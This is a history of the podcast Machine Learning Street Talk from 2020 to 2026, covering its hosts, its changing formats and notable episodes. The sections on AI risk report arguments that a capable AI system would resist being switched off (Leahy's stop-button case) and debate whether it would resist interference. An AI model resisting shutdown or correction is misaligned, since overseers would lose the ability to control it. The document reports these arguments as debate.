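# Machine Learning Street Talk: its founding, hosts and changing format, 2020 to 2026

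## How the show began: three YouTubers and a weekly paper discussion, April to August 2020

Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) is a technical interview show about artificial intelligence, published on YouTube and as an audio podcast. Tim Scarfe runs it, and Keith Duggar, who has a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), appears regularly. New episodes come out about once a week and cover AI research, cognitive science, neuroscience and the philosophy of mind. Most feature one guest. In a recent episode, Scarfe talked with Robert Lange, a founding researcher at the company Sakana AI, about a system that combines language models with evolutionary search. Lange first came on the show in July 2020, as a doctoral student in Berlin. MLST was then less than three months old, and a different group of people made it. The dates and credits for those months come from the hosts'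 own episode descriptions, which are the main record of the period.

### Machine learning on YouTube in early 2020

By 2020 researchers were publishing machine learning papers faster than anyone could read them. Yannic Kilcher, one of the show's founders, had once tried to keep up with them all. In the DagsHub interview *Simplifying Complex Ideas with Yannic Kilcher*, he described a bot that downloaded each day's new papers from the preprint server arXiv "when this was still possible". He read every title and abstract, and some of the papers in full. He also argued that the field had grown so quickly that most conference reviewers were new to it. He put more trust in researchers trying a method and telling each other whether it worked.

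In a written Q&A, Weights & Biases' *AMA with Yannic Kilcher, ML & AI Content Creator*, Kilcher recalled that YouTube had plenty of videos for beginners and plenty of conference talks for researchers, but that only a university education covered the level in between.

In *Starting a YouTube Channel*, a post of 14 June 2020, Ryan Adams (2020) described a somewhat different gap. Adams, a computer scientist at Princeton, had co-founded the podcast Talking Machines and co-hosted its first two seasons. He wrote that YouTube had "zillions" of deep learning explainers and many online lectures, but much less that set out the broader technical context of machine learning or gave a sense of research as something people do. Kilcher had complained about the level of existing material, which a good explanation of a paper can address. A video of one person annotating a paper can easily leave out the context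 and people Adams wanted to see, and a conversation with the paper's author is more likely to include them. Adams did not mention MLST, which had started seven weeks earlier and was already holding such conversations.

The pandemic led both of them to make videos. Adams had to move a course of more than 100 students online, and because they were spread over 11 time zones, he recorded the lessons in advance. Kilcher told DagsHub that he suddenly had free time and set out to upload a video every day alongside his doctorate. People stuck at home were watching more, which helped the channel grow.

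### The hosts

Kilcher had posted his first videos in 2017. He was reading obscure papers on planning in reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards) and thought a recording might help the next person who had to read them. For a long time he got perhaps 100 views a video, but one did much better. It covered *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer architecture behind today's language models. He would read a paper until he understood it, preferably sleep on it, then record his explanation in a single take. Viewers heard him but saw only the paper. He began to appear on camera more about when Street Talk started, and wore sunglasses hoping they would make him harder to deepfake. The podcaster Charlie You (2020) introduced him that November, in *Yannic Kilcher*, as a doctoral candidate at ETH Zurich. He later became chief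 technology officer of DeepJudge, which builds software for legal documents.

Scarfe ran a channel called Machine Learning Dojo. He had done his academic work at Royal Holloway, University of London. It included *Segmentation of electronic dance music* (Scarfe, Koolen and Kalnishkan, 2014), which presented an algorithm for finding where one song gives way to the next in a DJ's mix. Scarfe was interviewing researchers before Machine Learning Street Talk existed. A later description in the show's feed links to a 2019 conversation with Marco Ribeiro, co-creator of LIME, a widely used method for explaining a model's individual predictions. The feed also carries an episode from the Dojo channel, whose description mentions a series of "paper review" calls in which one participant took the others through a paper, so Scarfe was already familiar with discussing papers in a group.

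Connor Shorten, the third founder, ran Henry AI Labs, another channel with videos about research papers.

### Who founded it

The description of the first episode, dated 24 April 2020, opens with the words "Three YouTubers" and names Scarfe, Shorten and Kilcher, with links to their channels. In it they say "We made a new YouTube channel called Machine Learning Street Talk" and promise a discussion every week. Duggar is listed after them as one of four special guests, with Mathew Salvaris, Eric Craeymeersch and Dmitri Soshnikov.

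Duggar was there from the first episode but was not a founder, though he could easily be mistaken for one. A list of four founders merges the people who started the channel with the people who ran it afterwards. In an undated later description, the makers of Machine Learning Street Talk named Kilcher, Scarfe and Duggar as the channel's managers and left Shorten out. By June 2022, Scarfe and Duggar were listed in the audio feed's heading as running the show, with Kilcher appearing regularly.

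### The first episode: POET

The first discussion lasted 73 minutes, according to the episode list on the podcast app Metacast (Machine Learning Street Talk, 2020). It covered POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), an algorithm that Rui Wang and colleagues published in 2019 and extended in a second paper in March 2020.

Most machine learning starts from a problem that a person has chosen. POET produces its own problems while it learns to solve them. In the 2019 experiments the problems were obstacle courses and the solutions were controllers for a simulated two-legged walker. The algorithm starts with an easy course and one walker, then repeats three steps:

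1. It trains each walker on the course it is paired with.
2. At intervals it makes altered copies of the existing courses, with wider gaps, say, or taller stumps. It keeps a copy only if the current walkers find it neither trivial nor hopeless, and it favours copies that differ from the courses it already has.
3. It tries walkers on one another's courses. Where a newcomer does better than the walker already there, the newcomer takes its place.

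The swapping in the third step matters a good deal because a walker can learn a way of moving on one course that it needs on another, where training on the second course alone would never have produced it. Wang and colleagues found that POET solved some courses that walkers trained directly on them could not. The 2020 paper added a more general test of whether a course is truly new and a richer way of generating terrain.

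The hosts were interested in the larger idea behind POET. In the first episode description in the Machine Learning Street Talk feed, they called methods like POET "open-ended" or "AI-generating" algorithms, and argued that a machine may be better than a person at designing its own curriculum because the best sequence of lessons might be counter-intuitive. They compared the growing tree of problems and solutions to natural evolution, which produced human intelligence as a side effect, and asked whether this could be the next big thing in machine learning. POET's results covered only a walker on an obstacle course, which is a long way from human intelligence. The episode set a pattern that the hosts kept to, in which they began with a specific paper and then asked what it might mean for intelligence in general.

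The description also links to two videos by Kilcher and one by Shorten on the same research, where listeners could find the paper explained step by step. The new channel added a discussion of the paper among several people.

### Formats tried by July

The audio feed lists 15 episodes in the 12 weeks from 24 April to 17 July, somewhat more than the promised one a week. These are the audio release dates, which did not always match the video's. Three episodes are dated 19 May, and the description of the CURL episode links to an "original" on YouTube.

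| Date in audio feed | Subject | Guests or format |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | POET | Three hosts and four special guests |
| 2 May | CURL | Aravind Srinivas, co-author |
| 19 May | T5 language model | Three hosts |
| 19 May | Lottery Ticket Hypothesis | Jonathan Frankle, co-author |
| 19 May | Yann LeCun's conference keynote | Three hosts react |
| 22 May | Yoshua Bengio's conference keynote | Three hosts react |
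| 25 May | Planning in reinforcement learning | Harri Valpola, Curious AI |
| 2 June | Learning from single examples | Eric Craeymeersch (from Machine Learning Dojo) |
| 3 June | Machine learning engineering | Jordan Edwards, Microsoft |
| 6 June | GPT-3 language model | Three hosts |
| 19 June | François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* | Paper discussion |
| 24 June | Translating programming languages | Three Facebook researchers |
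| 30 June | Graphs in machine learning | Zak Jost, YouTuber and Amazon scientist |
| 8 July | Pruning neural networks | Robert Lange |
| 17 July | Representation learning and AI in India | Sayak Paul |

The second episode was an interview with Srinivas, who had co-led the work on CURL, a method for learning to play games and control simulated robots from raw images. A program that learns only from pixels usually needs far more practice than one given the exact positions of everything in the scene. CURL narrows the gap by also training the program to recognise when two different crops come from the same image, which helps it form a useful summary of the image. According to the episode description, CURL was the first image-based method to come close to the learning speed of methods given that information directly.

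Frankle's 87-minute episode came closer to what Adams would ask for a few weeks later. The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis holds that a large neural network contains a much smaller one that could reach similar accuracy if trained alone from the same starting values. The hosts discussed this and several follow-up papers. They also asked Frankle how he got into research, what he read and what he was doing in technology policy, and thanked users of Reddit's machine learning forum for sending in questions.

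The three hosts had no guest for the T5 episode. T5 is a Google language model that treats every language task, such as translation, summarising or answering questions, as turning one piece of text into another. The hosts began with the paper's findings on model design, training data and the best use of extra computing power, then moved on to whether language can be understood without a body and how to measure intelligence. They were clearly still deciding what the show should be. In the description they asked listeners whether the chat was too technical, and whether they preferred "group discussions, interviewing experts, or chats between the three of us". Seven of the ten episodes dated after 19 May had guests, though there is no evidence that this was because of listeners' answers.

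The hosts also recorded reactions to conference talks. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's largest, moved online in 2020 because of the pandemic and opened its sessions to everyone, so the hosts could respond to the keynotes by LeCun and Bengio, two of the best-known figures in deep learning. LeCun spoke largely about energy-based models, which give a low score to combinations of data that fit together and a high score to those that do not. The hosts told listeners not to worry if they had never heard of these models, adding "neither had we!" Bengio spoke about consciousness and the difference between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1 and System 2. The reactions ran to 2 hours 12 minutes and 2 hours 34 minutes, about an hour longer than the author interviews, as the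 hosts worked through the talks section by section.

The Bengio episode also has about 13 minutes of opening material before the main introduction. The interview with Valpola three days later has 21 minutes. In it, Scarfe explained model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a model of its surroundings and plans by trying out actions inside it. Shorten went over related research, and Kilcher introduced the paper by Valpola and his collaborators, which addresses a planner's tendency to exploit errors in its own model by choosing actions that look excellent in simulation but do badly in reality. This prepared listeners to follow the conversation with Valpola about using the method to run paper mills and water treatment. The long opening was probably the most useful thing the show had tried so far for people without a background in the field.

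### Shorten leaves and Duggar joins

Shorten is last credited in the Machine Learning Street Talk feed on the 24 June episode, an interview with Marie-Anne Lachaux, Baptiste Roziere and Guillaume Lample of Facebook's research laboratory in Paris. He may have stayed a little longer, because the next three episode descriptions refer to the hosts only as "we". No episodes appear in the feed between 17 July and 7 September. When it resumed, the credits listed Scarfe, Duggar and Kilcher.

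The descriptions before and after the gap don't explain the change. Someone named Connor Shorten now hosts the podcast of Weaviate, which makes databases for AI applications. He is very likely the same person, because in an episode with Letitia Parcalabescu he talked about their shared background as YouTubers.

Duggar took part in five of the seven episodes dated September 2020. Only he and Scarfe were credited on 16 September, and Alex Stenlake, another newcomer, joined them on 22 and 29 September. Like Duggar, some other early guests returned as interviewers. Sayak Paul, whom the hosts had interviewed in July, helped question a Facebook researcher on 14 September, and Zak Jost joined a panel at the start of October.

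## Longer introductions and special editions, September 2020 to mid-2022

From autumn 2020, Scarfe, Duggar and Kilcher formed the core of a panel whose other members changed from week to week. Many of them had started as guests. Alex Stenlake had first come on to explain kernel methods, a family of techniques popular before deep learning. Connor Leahy, a machine learning engineer who founded the open research group EleutherAI, was a guest on 1 November and helped interview the neuroscientist Karl Friston six weeks later.

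The extra interviewers often knew the guest's subject well. Sayak Paul and Ayush Thakur, who had written an article about SwAV, a method for learning from unlabelled images, joined the interview with Mathilde Caron, lead author of the SwAV paper. Part of the interview covered reproducing her code. Connor Tann, a physicist and data scientist, discussed Bayesian statistics as a guest in January 2021, then in March helped interview Christoph Molnar, who wrote a book on explaining machine learning models. Not all the core hosts took part in every interview. Machine Learning Street Talk credits only Duggar and Leahy for the September 2021 interview with Jeff Hawkins, who has a theory of how the brain models the world.

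### From papers to brains, language and minds

The range of subjects widened quickly. In September 2020 the hosts discussed that summer's dispute over school exam grades in the UK, and in October they spent three episodes on *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix film about the harms of social media. Their guests for these were a cybersecurity expert, the founder of an AI ethics institute and a philosopher who writes about friendship. Episodes on research papers continued, and in March 2021 Scarfe began a series on the engineering of machine learning systems. But more and more of the guests worked on brains, language or the mind.

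Friston's episode, on 13 December 2020, was about the free energy principle. He holds that anything that survives in a changing world must act as if it were keeping surprise low. Surprise here measures how improbable a sensation is under the system's own model of the world. An organism can't calculate surprise directly, so it works with free energy, which is never smaller than surprise and is easier to compute. It can lower free energy by revising its model, or by acting so that its sensations match what it expected. The panel asked whether prediction is all that intelligence needs. They also discussed a limit of the principle, which describes systems that already persist but does not explain how they arose.

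In February 2021 Mark Bishop, a professor of cognitive computing, argued that no computer will ever understand or feel anything. He drew on John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in it by following written rules. His own argument is that, over any fixed period, an observer can match the changing states of almost any object, even a rock, to the steps of a given program. If running the right program were enough for consciousness, the rock would be conscious, and so would almost everything else. A common reply is that the match works only after the fact, and that the rock, unlike a real computer, would not have responded differently to different inputs.

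Several episodes covered linguistics. In November 2020, Walid Saba, who works on logic and language, argued that machines cannot learn to understand language from text alone. In May 2021, Bob Coecke, a physicist at Oxford, proposed that word meanings combine much as quantum systems interact. Saba returned as an interviewer in February 2022 and joined Scarfe and Duggar in asking the computational linguist Guy Emerson how a program might learn what words mean from the words that appear around them.

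### The recorded introduction grows

Few listeners could have followed all of this without help, and the hosts explained more and more of it at the start of episodes. In the SwAV episode, which Machine Learning Street Talk lists at 1 hour 28 minutes, the show introduction began at 9 minutes 33 seconds. The other start times below come from the hosts' published chapter lists, and the other lengths are the ones Machine Learning Street Talk lists for the audio version.

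| Date | Guest and subject | Main show starts | Audio length | Share before the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2020 | Mathilde Caron, unlabelled images | 9:33 | 1:28 (hours and minutes) | 11% |
| 1 November 2020 | Connor Leahy, AI risk | 15:16 | 2:04:35 | 12% |
| 4 November 2020 | Walid Saba, language | 35:55 | 2:20:32 | 26% |
| 6 December 2020 | Simon Kornblith, neural networks for images | 18:34 | 1:30:29 | 21% |
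| 13 December 2020 | Karl Friston, free energy principle | 36:02 | 1:51:24 | 32% |
| 20 December 2020 | Eray Özkural, AI risk | 48:39 | 2:39:09 | 31% |
| 3 January 2021 | Max Welling, physics in machine learning | 32:04 | 1:42:31 | 31% |
| 11 January 2021 | Connor Tann, Bayesian statistics | 5:10 | 1:35:25 | 5% |
| 20 January 2021 | Kenneth Stanley, objectives | 1:15:13 | 2:46:26 | 45% |
| 19 May 2021 | Bob Coecke, quantum models of language | 19:31 | 2:17:39 | 14% |
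| 4 January 2022 | Yann LeCun and Randall Balestriero, extrapolation | 48:19 | 3:19:43 | 24% |

Introductions grew longer, but unevenly. Tann's episode had hardly any, while Stanley's introduction was unusually long even for that winter. By December 2020, some introductions ran for half an hour or more before the guest appeared.

The hosts made at least some of this material after the interview. In the Friston episode, a chapter titled "How did we feel talking to friston?" comes about five minutes before he joins. The chapter list also includes a skit with what looks like a leftover editing note, "checked, but maybe make shorter". The hosts labelled the opening of Kornblith's episode a teaser "or 'short version'", so listeners with little time could presumably stop there.

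Scarfe also used the format to combine recordings from different times. A February 2021 episode on Bonsai, Microsoft's reinforcement learning platform, opens with his 57-minute account of the product and of why reinforcement learning is so hard to use. The second part is an interview recorded in January 2020, three months before MLST existed. The last part, which he called a "traditional street talk episode", dates from December 2020.

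### How the Stanley episode fits together

Kenneth Stanley was then a research manager at OpenAI. He had worked on POET, the subject of the show's first episode, and the hosts wrote that they had dreamed of having him on since the beginning. The main topic was *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, his book with Joel Lehman. They argue that setting a target works for modest goals but misleads people with ambitious ones, because the steps that lead to a great discovery rarely look like the discovery. For example, vacuum tubes led to computers, but nobody trying to build a computer from scratch would have started by inventing the vacuum tube.

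After a short welcome, the hosts spent three minutes explaining the episode's structure. They then set out the book's case with a series of examples. In one, a simulated robot has to find its way out of a maze. A program that rewards the robot for getting closer to the exit may trap it in a dead end near the exit. Stanley and Lehman's alternative, novelty search, rewards the robot only for ending up somewhere new, so it keeps exploring and can find the way out when the goal-driven program fails. Another example was Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring, and often arrived at images nobody had set out to make. Between examples, the hosts returned to POET and criticised machine learning researchers for chasing benchmark scores.

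Scarfe's last chapter before the interview, about four minutes long, is titled "How Tim applies these ideas to his life and why he runs MLST". He gives his reasons in the recording, but the written description doesn't include them. The title connects the show with Stanley's ideas, which suggests that Scarfe saw it as a way to follow his interests without a fixed goal. The show's varied subjects that winter fit this reading.

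The conversation with Stanley then ran for about 90 minutes. Listeners already knew the basic argument, so the panel could spend much of that time on objections. They asked whether he was only describing the familiar trade-off between exploring new options and exploiting known ones, whether objectives are just a matter of degree, and whether everything is novel in some sense. The last objection is a serious problem for novelty search, because a program can produce endless differences that nobody cares about. Someone has to decide which differences count, and much of the later discussion was about what makes a new thing interesting.

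With this approach, anyone who had come to hear Stanley had to wait an hour and a quarter or skip ahead. The hosts' next episode on the subject came three days later. It featured Lena Voita, who studies how translation models work, but opened with 21 more minutes on Stanley's book.

### Special editions

The hosts called some of their most ambitious productions "special editions", starting with a 28 November 2020 episode on GPT-3. The podcast version ran 2 hours 44 minutes even after heavy cuts, and the hosts sent listeners to YouTube for the full version and their experiments with the model.

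The next was *Geometric Deep Learning Blueprint*, of 19 September 2021. It featured Michael Bronstein, Petar Veličković, Taco Cohen and Joan Bruna, who were writing a book that explains many kinds of neural network through symmetry. A cat remains a cat wherever it sits in a photograph, so a network that treats every position alike does not have to learn to recognise cats separately in each one. The four researchers apply the same reasoning to other data, such as molecules. The order in which a chemist numbers the atoms does not change the molecule, so it should not affect what the network predicts about it.

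After that, no episode appears in the audio feed until 4 January 2022, a gap of more than 15 weeks. The hosts gave no reason for it in their descriptions.

The show returned with a 3-hour-20-minute episode featuring LeCun and Balestriero. The hosts produced it like a special edition, with a long three-part introduction, but the feed does not label it as one. The guests had argued in a paper written with Jérôme Pesenti that neural networks always extrapolate. By their definition, a network interpolates only when a new example falls inside the smallest convex region containing all its training examples. This almost never happens with data as complex as images, because the number of examples needed to fill the space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

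Under that definition, someone can accept LeCun's result and still agree with the AI researcher François Chollet, a guest in April 2021, that neural networks suit problems with a smooth structure they can learn and struggle with problems that lack one. The hosts wrote that the discussion had "completely changed" how they thought about neural networks. They brought up Balestriero's work with several other guests that spring, especially his finding that many networks divide their input into regions and apply a simple linear rule in each.

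The *Emergence* special edition of 29 April 2022 begins with a 49-minute introduction on how simple parts can produce complex behaviour. Its main example is the cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell's updates depend only on its neighbours. Daniele Grattarola then spends about an hour on his own work, in which a neural network learns the update rules and the cells can be connected in any pattern instead of a grid. The credits name six other researchers, including the philosopher David Chalmers. Another special edition, with the linguist Noam Chomsky, is numbered 78 and followed an ordinary interview of 16 June 2022.

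### Unplugged

In February 2022 the hosts began to label some episodes "Unplugged". There were seven by mid-April, with guests including Stanley, Saba and Alexander Mattick, a member of Kilcher's online community. The label is at best a loose guide to how much editing an episode received. Some were plain conversations, as the name suggests, such as the interviews with Mattick and with Andrew Lampinen of DeepMind, which start straight away. But the episode with Letitia Parcalabescu, who runs the YouTube channel AI Coffee Break, opens with 15 minutes from Scarfe on an article by the psychologist and deep learning critic Gary Marcus. Saba's has more than 23 minutes before the main show, and several conversations without the label had shorter openings than that.

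Machine Learning Street Talk released 12 episodes in just over seven weeks, between 22 February and 14 April 2022. The previous 12 had taken almost ten months. Shorter preparation is a likely reason for the faster pace, though the show had also gained a sponsor in January.

### Changing views of GPT-3

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, was a language model with 175 billion adjustable values. When users gave it a few examples of a task in ordinary text, it could often do the task without further training. In their first discussion of it, in June, the hosts asked whether it was reasoning or reciting what it had memorised, and whether it could do arithmetic. They returned to the question in September. On 1 November Leahy told them that in 2017 he had thought deep learning was dead, but that he now thought the opposite.

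Three days later Saba made the opposing case. People leave out whatever they expect a listener to fill in. When a waiter says that table four wants the bill, for example, the listener understands that the customers at the table want it. Saba argued that a model trained on text can't learn this missing information, because it was never in the text.

On 8 November the hosts recorded a 13-minute chapter titled "GPT-3, we have changed our minds". The description does not give their old or new views, but they had probably become more impressed, since the next chapter is about whether writing instructions for such models could become a new form of software development. By the special edition later that month, they had all experimented with GPT-3, and they invited both Leahy and Marcus to discuss it.

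The hosts' change of mind did not last. In April 2022 they introduced research by Yasaman Razeghi, who had found that language models did better at arithmetic on numbers that appeared more often in their training text. The hosts concluded that the models did well at reasoning tasks only "because they memorise the dataset". Razeghi's result is good evidence that familiarity helps, but this correlation cannot show that memory is the whole explanation.

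These were opinions about the models of the time, and later models have made them out of date. Language models now write working software and prove new theorems. Saba had changed his mind by December 2022, about two years after he first made his case on the show. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that the models had learned non-trivial aspects of language from text alone, which he had not expected. He still thought they were too brittle and needed far too much data.

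### First arguments about AI risk

Leahy's interview of 1 November 2020 was also the show's first full episode on AI risk. He called the problem of making AI do what people want "philosophy with a deadline", and compared advanced AI to climate change, but with harder problems, less time and worse consequences. He also discussed the stop button. A system pursuing almost any goal will fail to reach it if someone switches the system off, so a capable enough system has a reason to prevent this, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive and it bears no one ill will. Leahy thought that AI would go wrong by default for reasons like these, and that nobody yet knew what to do.

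Seven weeks later Eray Özkural, an AI researcher and company founder from Turkey, attacked such warnings. He accused the physicist Max Tegmark, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, of using fear to capture research money and to stop people they disagreed with from building AI. He also doubted that a machine could improve itself so fast that it would soon become far more capable than humans.

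Even if the people giving the warnings had selfish motives, the stop-button argument could still be right. His doubt about runaway self-improvement matters more, because slower progress would leave more time to find and fix mistakes, though it would not remove the system's reason to resist being switched off. Leahy was not on the panel to answer, and the show did not bring together opponents on this question until later.

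### Politics and Kilcher's smaller role

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, came on the show in February 2021 to talk about ethics and "cancel culture" in machine learning. He had objected to a rule at NeurIPS, a leading conference, that required researchers to describe the wider effects of their work. He saw the rule as a filter for political views. The hosts began with four minutes of caveats and added a disclaimer that all opinions were personal. Politics and ethics took up about 70 minutes, and technical discussion of his research took less than 20.

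Domingos returned a year later, on 26 February 2022, to talk about machine learning. In a note with the episode, the hosts wrote that they had decided to stop discussing politics "due to its divisive nature". They did not mention the earlier interview, though the timing makes a connection likely. Still, the show covered AI policy in August 2024, when it released another interview with Domingos titled "AI should NOT be regulated at all!"

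Kilcher appeared less often over this period. He was on most panels in late 2020 and was still a frequent interviewer in early 2021. Two chapter titles from that May mention his doctoral hat and his work at a startup. Over the next 13 months, the show credits him as an interviewer on only two of 24 episodes, with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel in August 2021 and Yoshua Bengio in February 2022. Some episode descriptions list no panel, so he may have joined a few more. The hosts still described him as a regular in June 2022, but by about spring 2024 the show's introduction on Apple Podcasts named only Scarfe and Duggar.

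## Single-guest interviews, debates and filmed productions, mid-2022 to November 2026

The panels that had interviewed guests since 2020 dwindled during 2022. All three core hosts interviewed Yoshua Bengio that February, and Scarfe, Duggar and Mark Mcguill interviewed Walid Saba together as late as 16 December. Two weeks later, Scarfe talked to Pedro Domingos for 2 hours 49 minutes, and the credits list only Scarfe under the old heading "Panel". In 2023 and 2024, the Machine Learning Street Talk feed usually credited Scarfe as "Interviewer".

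Conferences may have sped up the change. Scarfe recorded several interviews at NeurIPS in late 2022, where one person could interview a researcher between sessions far more easily than a panel could. His interviews there with Yann LeCun and Randall Balestriero, who had been guests on a very long episode in January 2022, lasted half an hour in total.

Duggar still hosted some episodes. In July 2023 he interviewed Maxwell Ramstead about the free energy principle, after an introduction by Scarfe. That October he hosted a conversation between Karl Friston and the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, which Scarfe produced. But Scarfe conducted all five interviews released between 30 September and 2 November 2026.

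### Counting the recent episodes

Machine Learning Street Talk lists 100 audio episodes from 1 October 2024 to 2 November 2026. The counts below are based on episode titles. An episode counts as single-guest if its title names one person or gives one person's job, as in "Speechmatics CTO".

| Period | Episodes | One guest | Two or more | No guest in title | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
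| October to December 2024 | 17 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 106 minutes |
| 2025 | 53 | 35 | 12 | 6 | 76 minutes |
| January to 2 November 2026 | 30 | 24 | 3 | 3 | 78 minutes |
| Whole period | 100 | 75 | 16 | 9 | 78 minutes |

Episode titles are only a rough guide to the number of guests. One episode from October 2026 names a single guest in its title but has five speakers besides Scarfe, and a sponsored episode about the Tau programming language names nobody but has one guest. The audio feed lacks parts of some YouTube videos, such as the introduction to the Wolfram and Friston conversation, and may leave out other videos entirely.

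The show released about one episode a week in 2025 and one every ten days in 2026, though unevenly. It released none between 13 March and 4 May 2026, but nine in September. Episodes also became shorter after 2024.

Group conversations continued, but the group now usually consists of guests rather than interviewers. In December 2025, for example, five researchers discussed using category theory, a branch of mathematics about structure, to help neural networks carry out algorithms. In 14 of the 16 episodes with several guests, the guests appear to be colleagues or collaborators. They can add to one another's answers, but they are less likely to object to them than the old panels of interviewers were. Only two of the 100 episodes clearly bring together people known for disagreeing, and both are about AI risk.

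### How an episode is made

In a note published with Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* in early 2024, Scarfe said he had "baked" the chapter list into the audio file and asked whether it showed up in listeners' apps. He also apologised for accidentally exporting a few minutes of silence at the end. So he was then doing at least some of the final technical work himself, as well as appearing on the show.

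He has filmed in many places. In August 2024 he covered the AGI-24 conference in Seattle for a planned set of nine videos, recording a keynote by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach and interviewing him right afterwards. Another episode that month combined two conversations with the AI educator Jay Alammar, one recorded at Scarfe's house in August 2023 and the other in Toronto in May 2024. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Google DeepMind, talked outdoors for 26 minutes before his main December 2024 interview. Bach's November 2026 episode includes an interlude in a tea room.

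Editing has changed most at the start of episodes. Episodes in 2020 and 2021 had long introductions, but three of the five newest in the Machine Learning Street Talk feed begin instead with a "cold open", a passage of one to two minutes before the introduction. The longest opening of the five, at just over four minutes, introduces Akarsh Kumar, a doctoral student at MIT who uses AI models to search for interesting artificial worlds. Scarfe now puts some of the supporting material inside the conversation. Kumar's interview, for example, includes a clip from Bert Chan, who created one of the artificial worlds discussed.

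Chapters and references have become more detailed. The September 2026 interview with Leonardo de Moura, creator of the proof-checking software Lean, has 21 chapters and 28 timestamped references. De Moura describes how a purported proof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, got past two separate checkers, apparently by exploiting a different bug in each. One reference is to the original bug report, so listeners can compare it with his account. The references also give some idea of the reading behind an interview, although an editor could compile them afterwards. For the February 2025 episode with Sepp Hochreiter, co-inventor of a widely used kind of neural network, the show supplied background reading along with the transcript.

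The show has changed how it publishes transcripts. Saba's December 2022 episode had one on Descript, an editing program. In 2023 the show used Google Docs for some transcripts, and in late 2024 it commonly offered PDFs, some with summaries and selected quotations. Four of the five newest episodes link to a service called Rescript.

### What counts as documentary-style

The clearest example is *Mathematics Just Changed Forever*, released on 26 October 2026. The show calls it a documentary and a film. Scarfe built it around a conversation with Kevin Hartnett, whose book tells the history of Lean. De Moura and the mathematicians Jeremy Avigad, Kevin Buzzard and Paul Lessard also speak in it.

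The film opens with Thomas Hales, who in 1998 finished a proof about the densest way to stack oranges. The proof relied so heavily on computer code that the journal *Annals of Mathematics* could not determine whether it was true. The film then follows Lean from a side project at Microsoft to a tool that mathematicians use to check one another's work. The second half covers AI and what the contributors call the formalisation gap. A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement written in code, but someone still has to make sure that the code expresses the theorem people had in mind. De Moura's own 74-minute interview had come out 26 days earlier. In the film he is one of several contributors, and the material is arranged by subject.

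By this standard, the July 2025 episodes on "fractured" representations are harder to classify. The show released a 15-minute introduction on 5 July and a conversation of 2 hours 16 minutes with Kumar and Kenneth Stanley the next day. Kumar, Stanley and two colleagues had compared networks that draw the same picture. Visitors to Stanley's Picbreeder website had bred some of these networks step by step, and those were neatly organised inside, with separate parts controlling separate features of the picture. Conventionally trained networks could produce the same picture, but their internal structure was tangled. The introduction explains the idea and the conversation explores it, much as in Stanley's 2021 episode, but the 2021 introduction was far longer and was in the same file as the conversation. The show later described a YouTube video with Stanley on this subject as a documentary. That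 video may be one of the July productions under another title, or a separate edit.

The special edition of 23 January 2026, *Why Every Brain Metaphor in History Has Been Wrong*, looks closer to a documentary. It runs for 42 minutes, and its title names a subject but no guest. The show also released a 53-minute interview with Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher of neuroscience, on the same day.

The June 2023 "special edition" with the philosopher Daniel Dennett is an interview with a ten-minute introduction, so the label alone does not distinguish a production from an interview. Extra production did not always please the audience. After a December 2022 special edition with David Chalmers, the show released a second version without music because the original was too loud in places and some of the percussion was distracting. Two months later, it offered an episode with the philosopher Luciano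 Floridi in versions with and without music.

### Debates about AI risk

AI risk, an occasional subject since 2020, became a regular one in spring 2023, after the release of GPT-4 and an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. Between 1 April and 2 July, Machine Learning Street Talk released episodes on the letter, a US Senate hearing about AI and Dennett's warnings about "counterfeit people", as well as interviews with Connor Leahy and the AI safety educator Robert Miles.

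The show also began to host debates between people who disagreed. Leahy, by then head of the AI safety company Conjecture, took part in at least three. In June 2023 he faced Bach, who argued that general intelligence emerges from civilisation and not from individuals. His debate with the hacker and entrepreneur George Hotz later that summer was the most formal. According to Machine Learning Street Talk, Hotz opened with about six minutes on intelligence and power, and Leahy followed with about six on the technical problem of alignment (making AI do what people want) and the difficulty of getting people to coordinate.

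In early 2024 Leahy debated the physicist Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, for nearly three hours. Verdon founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement to advance technology as fast as possible. The two first argued at length about whether facts about the world can determine what people ought to do, and the chapter called "AI discussion" begins an hour and two minutes in. Later they discussed war, open-source designs for fighter aircraft and whether attackers or defenders gain more from new technology, then spent 36 minutes on institutions and regulation. Machine Learning Street Talk also offered paying supporters separate interviews with each man from before and after the debate. Some of this material went into a later public episode, *Connor Leahy*.

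### Yudkowsky and Wolfram

*Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk*, released on 11 November 2024, is the longest of the 100 recent episodes, at 4 hours 18 minutes. In the conversation, Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI threatens human survival because it is hard to align and may develop goals that conflict with human values. Wolfram accepted that there were risks but questioned whether AI systems would necessarily pursue goals in the way Yudkowsky fears.

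Wolfram and Yudkowsky disagree partly about prediction. Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility holds that for many processes, the only way to find out what will happen is to run every step. If that applies to advanced AI, nobody can be sure that a system is safe or that it will head for one particular disaster. Yudkowsky has long argued that people can sometimes predict a result without predicting the steps, as when a beginner playing a grandmaster can be fairly sure of losing without foreseeing the grandmaster's moves.

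Another part concerns what it means for a machine to have a goal. The two men spent more than 20 minutes on explanations by purpose and by mechanism. A thermostat, for example, can be described as trying to keep a room at 20 degrees or as a piece of metal that bends and closes a switch, and both descriptions are correct. If describing a far more capable system in terms of goals still predicts what it will do in situations it has never encountered, people have reason to worry about which goals it has and whether it would resist interference. If the goal is only a convenient way for an observer to summarise past behaviour, that worry is weaker, though a system without stable goals could still do great damage.

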